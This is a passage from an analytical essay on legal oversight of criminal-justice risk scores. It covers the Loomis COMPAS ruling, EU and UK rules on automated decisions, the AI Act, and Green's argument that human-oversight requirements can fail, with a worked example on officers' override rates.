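The court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his record that came with the report, including one that listed 12 earlier arrests. It added that the sentencing judge could use other information to individualize the sentence, and that considering sex made the forecast more accurate. The first answer is only partly convincing, because Loomis could have shown an error in the number of arrests but not whether it had affected his score.

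The court did limit what judges may do with COMPAS. They may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score has to state these limits and give five warnings:

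- The tool's owner has kept secret how it weighs facts and calculates scores.
- The scores come from data about groups, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
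- The developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court expected officials to update the warnings as evidence changed. The warnings advise judges to be cautious but don't specify how cautious to be. A judge who learns that some studies have raised questions about race still doesn't know how much, if at all, to discount a Black defendant's high score.

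Loomis's judge had not seen the five warnings. The court upheld the sentence partly because he later said it would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. He was claiming that the score had matched his judgment but had not influenced it. His statement is weak evidence, because he made it after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and at the original hearing he had named the risk assessment among his reasons. In Green and Chen's experiments, people whose priorities changed after they saw a score seemed unaware of the change.

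Two justices wrote separately about how judges should treat the score. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to explain the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance in each case. Her rule would give an appeal court more to examine, since the majority required judges to explain the other factors but not the score. The rule would also be hard to follow. Abrahamson reported that the justices themselves repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers.

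### Europe: when a score becomes a decision

Police and criminal courts in the European Union work under *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), usually called the Law Enforcement Directive. Article 11, reproduced in *CHAPTER II Principles* (2020), requires member states to ban decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. Member states can make exceptions by law, but must then provide safeguards, including a right to human intervention.

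The word "solely" seems to exclude most risk assessment tools, because an officer or judge makes the final decision. A bank could make the same argument about a credit score. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. The Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide whether that score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law.

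Verfassungsblog (2023) sets out the three conditions in Article 22: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. Software plainly produced the score, so the dispute was about whether a score could be a decision. The court held that it could if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It accepted the German court's account that the bank refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was poor.

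The judges were worried about a gap in protection. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains that the case involved the agency, the bank and the customer. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency could avoid Article 22 by describing its score as preparation.

The ruling does not settle how the law applies to the police, because the court was interpreting the GDPR and not the Directive. But the two articles are worded similarly enough that a court could apply the same reasoning. The closest parallel is the domestic violence score that Basque police send to judges, who cannot see the answers used to calculate it. If judges there almost always refused protection after a low score, the score would closely resemble SCHUFA's. But at least one Basque judge has overruled a low score, and Spanish judges appear to give VioGén's ratings fairly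 little weight.

The argument is weaker when one police force both produces the score and acts on it, because the force is then responsible for the whole process and there is no separate agency to escape the rules. An acceptance rate of 95%, like the one reported for VioGén, would not be enough to prove that officers draw strongly on a rating, since officers can agree with a rating without being influenced by it. Even if a court treated the rating as an automated decision, the country could authorise it by law and provide the safeguards.

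### The AI Act and the British test

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI systems to predict, solely from profiling or from a person's personality traits and characteristics, whether that person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime.

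A police force could not, for example, let software pick out a teenager as a future burglar because of his age, address and family. But it could use software to help analyse his links to a burglary if officers had already found his fingerprints at the scene. This exception covers assessing a person's involvement in a particular crime, not predicting whether they will offend again. Tools that predict reoffending from more than profiling can fall outside the ban, but the Act classes them as high risk.

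Sanz Gallardo argues that the rules for high-risk AI are needed to protect judicial independence. In her view, judges are not fully independent if the police information they receive has passed through a system they cannot examine, even if nobody has pressured them.

The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and justice. Some simple points-based tools may not count as AI under the Act.

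Under the UK's new test, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. When a police force judges whether human involvement was meaningful, it must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. According to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, the UK has replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made a parallel change to the law on police data.

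An officer who clicks "accept" without reading anything would probably fail the test. Her force could generally still use the tool if it provided safeguards, unless the decision used especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The force would normally have to tell the person about the decision and let him challenge it and ask for a human to intervene.

### Green's case against human oversight rules

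Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such rules can do more harm than good. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement, though none of the seven defined it precisely. His argument has five steps:

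1. Governments present human oversight as the safeguard that makes risky tools acceptable.
2. It protects people only if the overseers can recognise a tool's mistakes and give proper weight to what the tool leaves out.
3. Most research suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
4. The rules therefore make flawed tools look safe without fixing them.
5. When a tool causes harm, the officer or judge who was supposed to catch the mistake takes the blame, although managers and vendors chose and designed the system.

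For the third step, Green cites evidence that people follow bad advice, reject good advice and remain prone to automation bias even after training. Police in London, for instance, believed a live facial recognition system's matches about three times as often as the matches were correct. He also points out that agencies often buy a tool because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which can be harder than making their own.

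Green uses *Loomis* as an example of the fourth step. The court welcomed risk assessment as a way to improve sentencing, but approved its use in this case because it had made no difference. Green argues that there is no reason to show a judge a score that may never change a sentence. A defender of the ruling could answer that a score may be one influence among several without deciding the outcome. That position is coherent, but it doesn't fit well with the court's reliance on the judge's claim that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

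An arrest in Detroit illustrates the fifth step. Police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. The detective should have noticed an obvious mismatch, but he had not chosen to give detectives a system that the chief himself had said was wrong 96% of the time.

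Green accepts that American judges often depart from the tools' recommendations, but argues that they usually do so badly. New York's judges, for example, rejected most recommendations to release people charged with violent felonies. This shows that human oversight is not always a rubber stamp, but it does not refute Green's argument.

Frequent departures from a tool's recommendations can be an unreliable sign of good oversight. In a hypothetical case, a tool makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, and 20 of them are wrong.

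| Officer | Overrides | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations spoiled | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Officer A | 5 | 4 | 1 | 17 |
| Officer B | 30 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

errors remaining = 20 − corrected + spoiled

Officer B has some ability to spot mistakes. If she had chosen 30 recommendations at random, she would have corrected about six and spoiled 24. She still makes things worse, because an override reduces errors only if it is right more than half the time. Officer A accepts 95% of the recommendations and does best. (The table treats all errors as equally serious, which they may not be.)

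Some European and British guidance that predates the current UK law warned that regulators should treat decisions as solely automated if reviewers agree with the tool too often. A regulator who applied that advice mechanically would investigate Officer A but not Officer B.

The evidence on real overrides is more mixed than Green suggests. Angelova and colleagues' later study supports him, but the results from Dane County are more encouraging, and Green acknowledges that those from Allegheny County are too. People seem able to oversee some tools in some conditions, which is a reason to test each arrangement.

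He also argues that if a tool needs many overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it. This is sensible when the tool keeps making the same mistake, but some exceptions are too rare to build into a formula, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. Wisconsin's corrections department expected staff to disagree with tools such as COMPAS in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the tools could not detect. Expecting some overrides doesn't mean that a tool is bad, but staff may still override it in the wrong cases.

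The fourth step is harder to prove than the third. Green shows that officials defend tools by pointing to human oversight, but not that they would have abandoned the tools without it. A tool with imperfect oversight may also be better than no tool. In his first experiment with Chen, people made more accurate forecasts with a tool than without one.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify a tool in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the tool only with democratic approval. This would place responsibility on the people who choose the tool, but good evidence can take a long time to produce. Dane County's full results appeared more than four years after its trial ended.

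### An officer who accepts nearly every score

Suppose a custody officer accepts 95 of every 100 risk scores. The American rulings apply to sentencing judges, and the others apply in different places, but the table shows what each would require if it applied to her.

| Rule | What it would demand |
|---|---|
| *Malenchik* | Other evidence must support each decision. She may ignore the score. |
| *Loomis* | She must receive the written warnings and give independent reasons for each decision. |
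| Law Enforcement Directive | She must take some real part in the decision, or national law must authorise it and provide safeguards. |
| SCHUFA ruling, if it extends to police | If she draws strongly on the score, it may count as an automated decision despite her signature. |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Her force must give her the training and authority to question a high-risk system. |
| UK law | Her involvement must be meaningful, or the force must provide safeguards. |
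| Green's proposal | Her force must show that its oversight works before it adopts the tool. |

Accepting 95% would not automatically put her in breach of any of these. She might spend ten minutes reading each file and usually agree, or click through all 100 in fifteen minutes. Investigators would need to know what she read, how long she took and, ideally, what she thought before she saw the score.

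The written reasons that *Loomis* requires would not reliably show whether a judge made her own decision or deferred to the tool. If the tool rates a man as high risk because of his violent record, the judge can write "violent record" as mechanically as some Kentucky judges wrote "flight risk", and her reason would come from the same facts as the score.

Spanish officers may raise a VioGén rating but not lower it. Under the policies that Green reviewed, oversight seems to be meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority to override the tool. An officer who thinks a woman is in more danger than the rating indicates can override it. If she thinks the rating is too high, she cannot, even when the police are about to start monitoring a man's movements. She could therefore provide meaningful oversight for the woman but not for the man.
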